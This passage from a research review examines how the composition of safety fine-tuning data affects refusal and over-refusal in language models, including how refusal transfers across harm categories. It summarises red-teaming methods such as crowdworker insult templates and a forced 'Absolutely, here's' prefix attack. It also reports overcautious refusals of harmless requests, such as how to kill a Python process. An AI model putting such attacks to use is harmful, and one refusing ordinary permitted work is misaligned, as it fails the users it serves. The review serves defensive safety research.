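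The effect was less clear for some words. The apology rate for "kill" fell by only six points, or three questions out of 50, when the statements were paired with that word. The rate for "money" fell from 60% to 36% when the statements were paired with "money", but it also fell to 42% when they were paired with other words. The apology evidently depends partly on particular words and partly on something broader.

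### Explaining the request before refusing it

If the first words matter this much, a developer could put reasoning before the refusal. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Think Before Refusal* on 15 base models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,800 Alpaca instructions and 200 requests picked by hand from Anthropic's red-teaming data to cover the categories of inappropriate content. In one version, every safety answer was a plain refusal. In the others, each answer described what the user was asking for before giving a standard refusal. Either the base model being trained or GPT-4 wrote these descriptions.

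Llama 2 70B answered 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on plain refusals and 96% after training with GPT-4's descriptions. Its rate of harmful answers stayed at 0% on XSTest's unsafe prompts and 1% on malicious instructions. GPT-4's descriptions worked better than the models' own, and larger models within a family gained more from them than smaller ones did.

Another test changed only how many of the 200 examples included a description. Si and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on eleven mixtures, with descriptions in 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of 10 percentage points, and the model answered more harmless prompts as the proportion rose. Its reply to "How can I kill a Python process?" also changed. With no descriptions, the model replied that it would not assist with illegal or harmful activities. With descriptions in half the examples, it said that killing a Python process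 is generally not recommended and suggested restarting the computer. With descriptions in all of them, it noted that this is a programming question and recommended the "kill" command with the process number.

Si and colleagues detected refusals with a list of stock phrases, plus human checks, so they may have counted some evasive replies like the middle one as answers. Their 96% is therefore not comparable with the rates in *Refuse without Refusal*, where the judge would have marked that reply as a refusal. Still, in both papers the model over-refuses less when its answers start with the content of the request.

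### Questions and instructions

The wording of the request also affects both harmful answers and over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn questions from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset into commands, so "What's the worst insult?" became "Compose a list of the worst insults". They then trained LLaMA 7B on the questions, the commands, or an even mixture of the two, using the same answers each time.

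Training on commands, questions, or an even mixture of the two made the model safer, though training on questions alone protected least against harmful commands. The mixture worked about as well as commands alone, so a developer may need only some examples in each form. Bianchi and colleagues present these results as a graph of harm scores, without giving the numbers in the text, and most of their harmful test prompts are commands.

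The other training data is a likely reason. The model also learned from 20,000 Alpaca examples, most of them commands with helpful answers. If every refusal follows a question, then every command in the training data gets a helpful answer, and the model can learn to use the form of a request to determine whether to comply. That would also explain why a mixture of questions and commands is enough, since the form of a request then no longer indicates whether to comply.

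The comparison is imperfect because the rewriting sometimes changed the request itself. The instructions to GPT-3.5 included a sample in which "How do I kill people?" becomes a request for a poem about ways to kill people. The poem is a milder request, so a model trained to refuse it may learn a stricter rule. Bianchi and colleagues also note that their test prompts vary little in phrasing.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no clear benefit from a wider range of attack styles, but their chat models had presumably already seen harmful requests in every ordinary grammatical form.

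### Dangerous facts and bad intentions

A harm category can also mix requests that demand different things of the model. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, divide harmful requests into three groups that cut across subjects:

| Group | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit harmful data | Contains a dangerous or forbidden item, without malicious intent | A user has seen good reviews of phenazepam, a psychoactive drug, and asks about trying it |
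| Implicit harmful data | Contains no such item, but shows malicious intent | A user says that everyone from a certain region is an idiot |
| Mixed harmful data | Contains both | A request that combines a forbidden item with a malicious aim |

"Explicit" here does not mean blatant. The phenazepam question is polite and perhaps innocent, but a model must know what phenazepam is to answer it safely, whereas it needs no special knowledge to respond safely to the insult.

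Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B Instruct with DPO on about 260,000 general examples plus safety data. They held the number of implicit safety examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 and raised the number of explicit ones from zero to 100,000. At first, adding explicit examples made the model safer on both explicit and implicit requests. Further explicit examples still helped with explicit requests but made no significant difference to implicit ones. Adding implicit examples beyond 3,000 also helped little.

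Their explanation is that each explicit example can teach the model two things. The first is a general habit of responding safely, which the model learns fairly quickly and which also helps with insults. The second is a fact about one particular item, such as a drug or a slur, which is useful only when that item comes up. Once the model has the habit, further explicit examples teach it only about more items, which doesn't help it respond to sarcasm.

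A later test gives this some support. When Tan and colleagues let a trained model look up relevant information and check its own answer, its safety score on explicit requests rose from 73% to 90% without further training. They added both aids at once, so some of the gain may have come from the self-checking. There was also less room to improve on implicit requests, since after plain DPO on 14,000 safety examples, Qwen scored 90% on those and 71% on explicit ones.

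The choice of forbidden items in the dataset may also have shaped the result. About a fifth of the explicit examples in the full database concern ideology and politics, and the safety rules forbid the model to mention certain political events. In one sample, a user asks what happened in Peking in the 1980s, and the approved answer leaves out a political event of 1989. A model can learn from pretraining that heroin is dangerous, but it is unlikely to learn which events a company wants it to avoid. Rules like these need an example for nearly every item, so explicit data might stop helping much sooner under a different developer's policy.

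### 13,000 examples against 60,000

Tan and colleagues conclude from these curves that about 13,000 well-chosen examples (10,000 explicit and 3,000 implicit) can be as effective as at least 60,000. Their main comparison adds 1,000 mixed examples. The table shows the results for Qwen 2 7B. The in-house test has 10,000 difficult prompts from users of the company's search app, and the last column averages a range of ordinary ability tests.

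| Training | Safe answers, in-house test | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Safe answers, WildChat | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 93.0% | 65.8% | 79.5 |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 69.9% | 95.3% | 84.7% | 79.3 |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 76.6% | 98.2% | 90.5% | 71.0 |
| New method, 14,000 chosen examples | 90.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% | 80.4 |

The strong result in the last row comes from a run that changed both the choice of examples and the training method. The new method is a modified form of DPO that learns only from the parts of each answer that score as clearly good or clearly bad. Plain DPO on the 14,000 examples, which the paper reports in a separate comparison of training methods, shows the effect of selection alone. It scored 75.3% on the in-house test, with an average ability score of 80.3.

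The chosen examples came within about one point of the 60,000 examples and beat the 20,000 by about five points, so the claim that they match the larger set holds on this test. The further gain to 90.8% came from the training method and is not evidence about how to choose data.

The results on public tests are less favourable to the new method. Across Qwen and Llama 3 8B, plain DPO on 60,000 examples was safer than the new method on 14,000 in three of four comparisons, by one or two points each time. Tan and colleagues also tuned their mix in earlier experiments, which probably inflates its results. A run on 14,000 examples drawn at random from the same pool would have been a better control than the run on 20,000.

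The best argument for the smaller set is its effect on ordinary abilities. Qwen's scores on the ability tests fell by more than eight points after training on the 60,000 examples, but did not fall after training on the 14,000. However, a developer who follows this advice is still dividing examples among categories, allotting 10,000 to dangerous facts and 3,000 to bad intentions instead of using the usual list of harms.

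### The reply from supporters of coverage

Someone who favours spreading examples across harm categories can accept nearly all of these results. *Refuse without Refusal* and the test of questions against commands held the mix of harms constant to isolate the effect of wording. The requests came from Anthropic's red-teaming record, which covers many kinds of harm, and Si and colleagues specifically chose theirs for coverage. Because every version of the data covers the same harms, these experiments can measure what better wording adds, but not what would happen if half of those harms were missing.

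Most of the large effects also concern a different failure, the refusal of harmless prompts. Rewriting the answers changed the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered by 30 points or more, but changed its rate of harmful answers by only a few points. Broad coverage is meant to prevent harmful answers on subjects that the developer might otherwise neglect. A model trained on excellent rationales about fraud and hate speech could answer every harmless question and still help with malware.

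*Refuse without Refusal* compared the harmful requests that each version of the model answered and found no systematic difference in the kinds of harm. However, failure rates of a few percent left few cases to compare, and all the versions had trained on the same subjects anyway.

Their results weakly suggest that better answers could make coverage more important. In all four models and on both direct tests, rationales that named the requested act led to slightly more harmful answers than vague ones did. The differences were one to five points, so they may mean little. But a model that learns "counterfeiting money is illegal" has learned something narrower than one that learns to apologize whenever a request sounds bad. The narrower lesson is why it will discuss balloons, but it might also leave the model less prepared for a harm it has never seen. Testing this would take four datasets of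 the same size and separate scores for every category. Two datasets would cover only fraud and two would cover many harms, with stock apologies in one of each pair and specific rationales in the other.

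## How far refusal transfers between categories

The four views differ in how much transfer they require. If a fraud example teaches a model to refuse malware requests as effectively as a malware example would, the division among categories makes no difference. If it teaches the model nothing about refusing malware requests, every category needs its own data. The arguments for a few hundred examples and for volume rely on strong transfer, while the argument for spreading data across categories assumes that transfer is incomplete. The view that content matters most is compatible with any amount of transfer.

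### A toy model

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A developer has 300 safety examples and ten harm categories. Each example counts fully towards its own category and counts as a fraction τ (tau) of an example towards every other. A category with n examples of its own therefore has

e = n + τ (300 − n)

effective examples, and the model fails on a share exp(−e/100) of its requests. With no effective examples it always fails, with 100 it fails 37% of the time, and with 300 it fails 5% of the time.

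If τ = 0.5 and all 300 examples are about fraud, the model fails on 5% of fraud requests. Each of the other nine categories has 150 effective examples and a failure rate of 22%, so the average across all ten is 21%. With 30 examples in each category, every category has 30 + 0.5 × 270 = 165 effective examples and a failure rate of 19%. The last column of the table gives the number of further fraud examples the fraud-only set would need to match the even spread's average failure rate.

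| τ | Average failure, all 300 in one category | Average failure, 30 in each | Extra examples needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | About 170 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.19 | About 14 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | None |

With no transfer, fraud examples cannot bring the average failure rate below 0.90, because the other nine categories always fail. At τ = 0.5, spreading the data across categories saves only about 14 examples, and collecting those might cost less than labelling and rebalancing the whole set. So partial transfer can be enough to make balance a minor concern, at least if the average failure rate is what matters.

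The advice to spread examples across categories also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose instead that a category is safe once it has 100 effective examples and fails completely below that. With no transfer, giving 100 examples to each of three categories protects those three, for an average failure rate of 0.70, while giving 30 to each of the ten protects none. At τ = 0.2, giving 50 examples to each of six categories protects those six, while 30 each for all ten still protects none. Once τ passes about 0.26, 30 each is enough to protect all ten.

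Real training probably lies between the two curves. Pham and colleagues' curve starts slowly but has no sharp threshold, and it combines all harms. The toy model uses the same τ for every pair of categories, although an example about phishing surely helps more with identity theft than with self-harm.

### Removing one category from the training data

Some transfer clearly occurs in models that have already had safety training, since Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' chat models became safer on topics absent from their new data. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that deliberately removed a category, using vision-language models, which take an image along with the user's text.

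The VLGuard dataset has 2,000 training images in four broad categories: privacy, risky behaviour, deception and discrimination. Each harmful image comes with one request and a refusal. Each harmless image comes with a safe question, which the model should answer, and an unsafe one, which it should refuse. One of these unsafe questions is a request for personal details about the people in a picture.

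They first varied the amount of safety data, fine-tuning LLaVA 1.5 7B on 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 samples plus a fixed amount of ordinary data. A small number was enough to make the model refuse plainly worded harmful requests, but this was an easy test because the original model already refused about 94% of AdvBench. Larger amounts helped more when the request ended with an order to begin the answer "Absolutely, here's". This attack succeeded 78% of the time on the original model and 12% after training on the full set.

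One test of transfer compared a model trained on 500 images drawn at random from the whole dataset with a model trained on 500 drawn after removing everything related to privacy. Both training sets also included 5,000 ordinary examples. The model trained without privacy examples still refused every harmful privacy image in the test.

Zong and colleagues call this result a promising sign that models can generalize to unseen harms, but they removed only one category. The test set has 69 harmful privacy images, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 4% even with a perfect score. A perfect score also doesn't imply complete transfer, because in the toy model, 500 examples about other harms would push failures below 5% at any τ above 0.6.

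The test was also fairly easy to pass. The same GPT-4 model wrote the training and test requests from the same instructions, so the two probably share a style. Every request about a harmful image in VLGuard ends in a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse whenever an image looked suspicious. Harmless questions about private-looking pictures would have tested this. The experiment suggests that a developer with broad data can miss one category without serious consequences, but that result doesn't apply to a developer whose only data is 500 examples about privacy.

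### Training on direct harm alone or bias alone

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test. The paper covers requests to locate something in an image, which the model answers with a point or a box. In one example, the user asks which area of a room someone could use to inject drugs without staff noticing. Qwen3-VL 8B refuses to answer in writing, but draws a box around a suitable spot when asked for one.

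The researchers tested three domains. Direct harm consists of requests like the one about drugs, in 15 categories. Social bias consists of questions that can only be answered with a stereotype, such as which people in a street scene use drugs. Situational safety concerns robots, with requests such as picking an object that will roll off a conveyor belt and injure someone. They never trained on the third domain.

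Their full training set had 120 refusals: 50 location requests about direct harm, 50 about bias, and 20 direct-harm questions that called for written answers. It also had 1,400 harmless requests with helpful answers and 1,548 ordinary examples of locating objects. They then retrained the original model without any of the bias data, or without any of the direct-harm data. The table gives the share of harmful location requests that each model refused.

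| Training data | Refusals in training | Direct harm | Social bias | Robot safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| Direct harm only | 70 | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% |
| Bias only | 50 | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% |
| Both | 120 | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% |

Training on either direct harm or bias also made the model much better at refusing requests in the other category. Training only on direct-harm examples produced 75% of the improvement on bias that training on both produced, and training only on bias examples produced 79% of the improvement on direct harm. The model trained only on direct-harm examples still complied with about a quarter of the biased requests.

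These percentages are not estimates of τ, because the last few failures are harder to remove than the first. The toy model allows a rough conversion. It implies that each effective example cuts failures by a constant factor, so the quantity to compare is the logarithm of the total reduction. The 50 location refusals about bias cut failures on bias from 85.0% to 9.3%, a factor of 9.1. The 50 about direct harm cut them to 26.6%, a factor of 3.2. This gives

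τ = log 3.2 / log 9.1 ≈ 0.53

and the same calculation for direct harm gives 0.55. It leaves out the 20 written refusals, which did not help with location requests when the researchers used them as the only refusals.

The two values agree surprisingly well, but the toy model does not fit the rest of the table. It predicts failure rates of 2.9% on bias and 1.5% on direct harm after training on both, but the actual rates were 7.2% and 3.5%. It also can't explain the robot results, where adding bias examples to the direct-harm data lowered refusal from 82.9% to 68.9%, a difference of about 23 of 164 requests. That drop could reflect chance differences between training runs, but it is a reason not to assume that a broader set always protects better against unfamiliar harms. The figure of about 0.5 should not be applied to other models or categories.

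Volume changed along with breadth in this experiment. The full set had 120 refusals, compared with 70 and 50 in the smaller sets, so some of its advantage may have come from having more examples. The experiment did not include a model trained on 120 refusals about direct harm alone, although the researchers already had nearly 1,800 such examples.

The direct-harm data came from a dataset with 15 categories of harm, so the result is closer to transfer from many harms to one more than to transfer from fraud to malware. This breadth may be why direct harm helped much more than bias with the robot requests. Even after training on both domains, transfer to robot safety was uneven. The model refused 97.2% of requests to harm a person but only 59.0% of those to damage the robot and 64.0% of those to damage property. Before training, it had refused almost none of the three when asked for a location.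 The new refusals carried over best to harms that the model already refused in writing. In written answers, the original model had refused 91.7% of the requests to harm people, compared with 28.2% for the robot and 40.0% for property.

A larger limitation is that Qwen3-VL had already learned to refuse most of these requests in writing, including 78.0% of the direct-harm requests and 88.8% of the biased ones. The new examples may mainly have taught it that it could also refuse when asked for a box. This lesson is the same for drugs and stereotypes, so it should transfer easily. A base model that has to learn which requests are harmful might show less transfer.

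### Harmless requests as a check on transfer

A model that refuses everything appears to transfer refusal perfectly if it is tested only on harmful requests. When Shayegani and colleagues removed all the harmless requests with sensitive themes from the full training set, the model refused at least 99.8% of harmful location requests in all three domains, including robot safety. But it also refused every harmless request in the bias test and 68% of those in the direct-harm test. Measuring only harmful requests would have suggested that τ was close to 1.

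The models trained on one domain pass this check. After training on direct harm alone, the model refused 3.3% of the harmless bias requests, up from 0.3% before training. After training on bias alone, it refused 4.0% of the harmless direct-harm requests, up from 1.0%. The models also located ordinary objects as well as before, so their refusals were not caused by a lost ability to draw boxes. The transfer between these two domains therefore seems to reflect a real ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The robot test had no harmless counterpart, so its high scores are harder to interpret.

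### A change of format can block transfer

In the same experiments, refusal transferred less between answer formats than between harms, at least in one direction. When the training data kept only the 20 refusals of requests for written answers, the model refused 1.8% of direct-harm location requests, none of the biased ones and 3.0% of the robot ones. All three rates were lower than before training, and refusal of biased requests fell the most, from 15.0%. But refusal of direct-harm requests for written answers rose from 78.0% to 86.5%.

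Refusal transferred well in the reverse direction. After training on only the 100 refusals of location requests, the model also refused 95.6% of direct-harm questions in writing. However, because its training data included no harmless questions with written answers, it also refused 55.0% of the harmless prompts in a separate test of over-refusal, up from 15.3%.

In that run the model saw only 20 refusals, alongside 1,548 requests for locations that it was supposed to fulfil. It could have learned to answer every request for a box with one. But the 20 refusals were enough to change its written answers, so a shortage of data is not the whole explanation.

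Zong and colleagues found that refusal also transferred poorly from text to images. They trained LLaVA on the text-only safety data from Bianchi and colleagues, along with ordinary examples. The model then refused all of AdvBench's text requests, but it still complied with 85% of unsafe requests about harmless images, down from 87%. Training on VLGuard reduced that figure to 0.9%. Bianchi and colleagues' data already cover many kinds of harm, so adding more harm categories in text would probably not have fixed the problem.

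Developers therefore have to cover different formats as well as different harms. A model that reads images or controls a robot could be trained on a perfectly balanced set of written refusals and still have almost no protection in the new format. For that model, the next 100 examples should probably repeat familiar harms in the new format before adding rarer harms in text.

### Training text models on one category

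Experiments on text models would answer the original question more directly, but the closest ones use unusual training methods. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, edited a small part of a chat model using harmful requests from one category. They identified the components that most affected whether the model refused, which made up less than 5% of its parameters. They then trained two copies of those components on the same requests, one to refuse and one to comply, and added the difference between the copies to the original model.

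An edit using only requests about crime raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal of crime requests from 42.2% to 83.6% and its refusal across all of SORRY-Bench from 75.0% to 95.2%. The edited model answered about 21 of the benchmark's 440 requests, fewer than the number in any three of its 44 categories. Refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. An edit using one category was evidently enough to strengthen refusal across most others in a model that already refused some harmful requests.

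The edit is much more forceful than ordinary fine-tuning, though. The researchers tried many strengths and chose the one that produced the most refusals while keeping over-refusal under a limit. Even a category's own data did not always work well. An edit made with legal requests raised refusal of harmful legal requests to only 42.6%, and one made with health requests raised refusal of harmful health requests to 51.4%. These categories include requests for professional advice that a model might reasonably answer, so the line between harmful and harmless is harder to learn. A developer might need more examples for them than for crime, however much refusal transfers between categories.

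Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained six models, each on one harm category, using a method that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers instead of teaching refusals. Each model was well protected in its own category. Protection carried over to other categories better from broad categories than from narrow ones such as cybercrime. If the same holds for refusal training, a developer who can cover only one category should choose a broad one, which would still spread the data somewhat.

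Transfer can look stronger than it is because one request can belong to several categories. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, used in an experiment that removes parts of a model instead of training it. A language model labelled every example with all the categories that applied, and the researchers kept only examples from one category that did not also belong to the test category. They checked the result by hand and removed overlapping requests from the test set too. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 examples remained, because smaller sets often damaged the model. Measuring transfer in refusal training would require similar filtering.

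### A general harm signal and what remains

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it represents different harms in the same way. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a general harm signal from the part specific to each category. They used three chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and the 11 categories of CatQA.

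For each category, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of requests that were as similar as possible except for the harm. In one pair, the harmful request is for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless one replaces the cannabis with heirloom tomatoes. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last word or word fragment of each request. They then subtracted the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones to get a vector v for the category. They did the same with pairs pooled from all 11 categories to get a general harm vector g.

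They then removed from v whatever pointed along g:

remainder = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ

where ĝ is g scaled to length 1. With only two dimensions, if g points along the first axis and a category's vector is (3, 4), the general part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). If general harm were all that mattered to the model, adding the remainder to the activations for a harmless request should not make that request seem harmful.

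The researchers tested this on 100 harmless requests. They added a category's remainder while the model read each request, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. In a second test, they gave the model each request directly and counted how often it now refused.

The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had strong effects, making harmless requests look harmful most often in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, including malware, fraud and economic harm, had little or no effect. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in each model, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97 (1 means an identical order).

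The effect on refusal was less consistent, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the remainder for hate raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals 1.0% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. A model can therefore pick up a category's own sign of harm without connecting it to refusal, and examples from that category might create the connection.

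This supports partial transfer. The categories share a general signal, so training on fraud can strengthen refusal of malware. Some also have signals of their own, which training on other harms might not affect. Malware and fraud, whose remainders had little effect, may depend mostly on the general signal and need fewer examples of their own than hate or adult content. But Park and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so this way of dividing data is untested.

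*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) provides independent evidence that the differences between categories are more than noise. It repeatedly estimated a category's refusal direction, each time from a new sample of 32 harmful requests that the model refused and 32 harmless ones that it answered. Directions from the same category were almost identical (cosine similarity typically at least 0.95), while those from different categories were less alike.

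None of these measurements gives a value for τ. Refusal might transfer completely between two categories whose directions have a similarity of 0.8, if both directions are strong enough to trigger it, or it might hardly transfer at all. Park and colleagues also set all the remainders in a model to the same length before adding them. This makes categories comparable but discards how large each remainder is in normal use, so one that has a strong effect when amplified could have almost none at its normal size.

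The two signals are not fully separate. When the researchers added a remainder at one layer, the activations in later layers usually moved towards the general harm signal, and by more than when they added random directions. Training that strengthens only a category's own signal could therefore also affect the general signal in later layers, and the general signal might respond to a new kind of harm that the model first detects in some specialized way.

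Park and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model already refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. This selection excludes the harmful requests that the model still answers, which are the ones a developer most needs to address, so it limits what a developer can learn from the study about a new safety dataset.

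## Whether a category's share of the data predicts which harms a model resists

If refusal transfers only partly between harms, a model should do worst on the harms with the fewest training examples. Researchers can check this because most public safety datasets contain far more examples of some harms than others. Kumar and colleagues compared each harm's share of their training data with how often the trained models gave harmful answers about it. The models failed more often on harms with small shares, though with large exceptions. Training differently on the same data then removed about three quarters of the failures on those harms.

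### How the imbalance arises

Most of the small safety sets in the earlier experiments derive from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, which *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and make it behave badly. The workers saw a short list of example topics but chose their own. The researchers encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, so someone who did not want to write about child abuse could write insults instead.

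Pay also affected the mix of attacks. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, so quick attacks paid better per hour. Some workers reused a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and changed only the group and the letter. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so the habits of a few workers had a large effect on the mix.

Workers could also try only the attacks they thought of. The models behind the assistant had trained partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs. They suspect that experts in the subject might have tried some.

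To measure the mix, reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics each.

| The five most common topics | Some of the less common topics |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and injustice | Child abuse |
| Hate speech and offensive language | Self-harm |
| Violence and incitement | Sexual exploitation and human trafficking |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating | Terrorism and organized crime |
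| Bullying and harassment | Animal abuse |

The sample covers only about 3% of the recorded attacks, and half of it comes from a model that received 8% of them. Workers did not know which model they were talking to, so the mix of topics is probably similar in attacks on the other models. "Other" was also a common label, so even 20 topics did not cover many of the attacks.

Some less popular attacks worked better than the most popular ones. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. A topic's share of the record therefore reflects how often workers chose it and is a poor guide to where the model most needed training.

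Later datasets have much the same skew because researchers reuse the prompts. Bianchi and colleagues' widely reused set was a random draw from Anthropic's record, which on average keeps the original proportions. If self-harm makes up 1% of a pool, a random draw of 500 examples will include about five on self-harm and a draw of 2,000 will include about 20, so the larger set has more examples of every harm but is just as uneven.

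Kumar and colleagues took 36% of their cleaned pairs from the HH-RLHF preference data, which probably has the same origin as the red-teaming record that Anthropic released in a repository called hh-rlhf. When they built a second training set from BeaverTails, they had to exclude prompts that it shared with PKU-SafeRLHF, which came from the same research group. A developer who combines several seemingly separate public datasets to cover more harms may be adding many of the same requests twice.

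### Which harms are scarce

Xie and colleagues found a different skew in test sets. Before building SORRY-Bench, they had GPT-4 sort the prompts from ten earlier safety datasets into their 44 categories. Breaking into computer systems, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more than their share of the prompts. Self-harm, animal-related crimes and violations involving personal information had far less. Fraud had about three times as many prompts as self-harm. Many categories had fewer than ten good prompts, the number SORRY-Bench uses for each category, so the researchers wrote new ones.

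An uneven test set can hide the effects of uneven training. If a model fails on half of all self-harm requests but only 1% of the test concerns self-harm, those failures add half a percentage point to its overall failure rate. Some training data also includes test prompts. *STAR-1* draws on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, two of the ten datasets that Xie and colleagues examined.

*STAR-1* selected its 1,000 examples from STAR-41K, a pool of about 41,000 harmful requests. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used the whole pool to teach smaller models to reason about safety, and they report the percentages that make it up. The last column of the table shows those percentages multiplied by the size of the pool.

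| Category | Share of STAR-41K | Approximate number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit or criminal behaviour | 30.2% | 12,400 |
| Harassment, hate and discrimination | 23.1% | 9,500 |
| Violence and physical harm | 13.4% | 5,500 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 10.7% | 4,400 |
| Privacy and personal data | 8.9% | 3,600 |
| Sexual and adult content | 6.7% | 2,700 |
| Self-harm | 3.6% | 1,500 |
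| Intellectual property | 3.4% | 1,400 |

Even after *STAR-1* removed duplicates, the pool had more than eight times as many requests about crime as about self-harm. Yet its normalized entropy is 0.88, fairly close to the 1 that an even split would give. The crime category also includes hacking, drug trafficking and terrorism, any of which could have fewer requests than self-harm.

A small share of a large dataset can still contain many examples. The 1,500 self-harm requests outnumber the entire safety sets in many of the earlier experiments. If a model needs a fixed number of examples per harm, 1,500 may already be enough for self-harm. Its small share would matter only if the much larger volume of other data weakened its effect. Pathmanathan and Huang's main results average over whole test sets, so they don't show whether their models did worse on self-harm.

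The red-teaming record contains a lot of hate speech and no requests for malicious code, while the older test sets contain a lot of hacking and fraud. A developer who trains a model on this kind of red-teaming data and evaluates it on those test sets will therefore test it heavily on harms that were rare in its training data. Kumar and colleagues' experiment is close to this setup.

### Share and failure, category by category

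Kumar and colleagues used about 7,400 pairs of safe and harmful answers to train three chat models whose refusals had been removed. They then had GPT-4o-mini assign every training and test prompt to one of eleven harm categories or to "Other". The test prompts came from AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. The table gives the harmful response rates for all three models together, after ordinary DPO and after the researchers' own easy-to-hard method.

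| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful responses, ordinary DPO | Harmful responses, easy-to-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
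| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 3.9% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Sexual abuse of children | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All categories with at least 5% of training | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |
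| All categories with under 5% of training | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 7.5% |

Seven categories each had less than 5% of the training prompts and together made up 14% of them, but they made up 39% of the test prompts. After ordinary DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of requests in these categories and 16.5% of requests in the remaining categories. Excluding "Other", which is hardly a kind of harm, lowers the second rate to 13.8%, so the true gap is slightly wider.

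Even in categories with little training data, the models were much safer than before training, when they gave harmful answers to about 85% of test requests on average. Malware had only about 155 training pairs, and its failure rate was 24.2%. Either 155 examples are enough to teach a model to refuse most malware requests, or much of the refusal transferred from training on other harms. The table doesn't show which.

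Child sexual abuse, the most striking exception, had the smallest share of any category, about 65 pairs, yet the models never gave a harmful answer in that category. Illegal activity had about 1,900 pairs and a failure rate of 21.6%, three times the rate for hate speech. Its failure rate was also slightly higher than that of adult content, which had about 155 pairs.

Across the eleven named categories, the rank correlation between training share and failure rate is −0.34 (calculated from the table, not reported by Kumar and colleagues). A value of −1 would mean that categories with smaller shares always had higher failure rates. With only eleven categories, −0.34 could easily be chance. Leaving out child sexual abuse changes the correlation to −0.78, which would be hard to attribute to chance, while adding "Other" to the eleven changes it to −0.20. A result that depends this much on one category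 is weak support for a general rule, but the pattern among the ten categories other than child sexual abuse is strong enough to need an explanation.

### Other reasons for the pattern

A shortage of examples is one possible explanation, but nobody assigned the shares at random, and the categories differ in many other ways. Kumar and colleagues do not report each category's failure rate before training, and the method that removed the models' refusals may have worked better for some harms than others. The models may never have stopped refusing requests about child sexual abuse, in which case the 65 training pairs contributed little to the perfect score.

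Xie and colleagues tested 56 models from many developers and found that they fulfilled requests involving harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes least often, at average rates of 9% to 11%. Most of the models readily gave legal advice. The developers did not all use the same training data, so something about the harms themselves probably explains part of the ranking. In pretraining text, people almost always condemn child abuse, and many people who aren't lawyers give legal advice.

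A high failure rate can also be deliberate. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused most requests for advice on adult topics, but GPT-4o answered most of them. Xie and colleagues connect the change to rules OpenAI published in 2024, which permit such discussions. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for legal advice that most other models answered, so a developer can evidently train a model to refuse them.

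Professional advice and political campaigning, the two named categories with the highest failure rates, are also the ones where people disagree most about what a model should refuse. More examples may not help much in these categories. When Kasliwal and colleagues edited a model using only legal requests, it still answered more than half of the harmful legal requests in their test.

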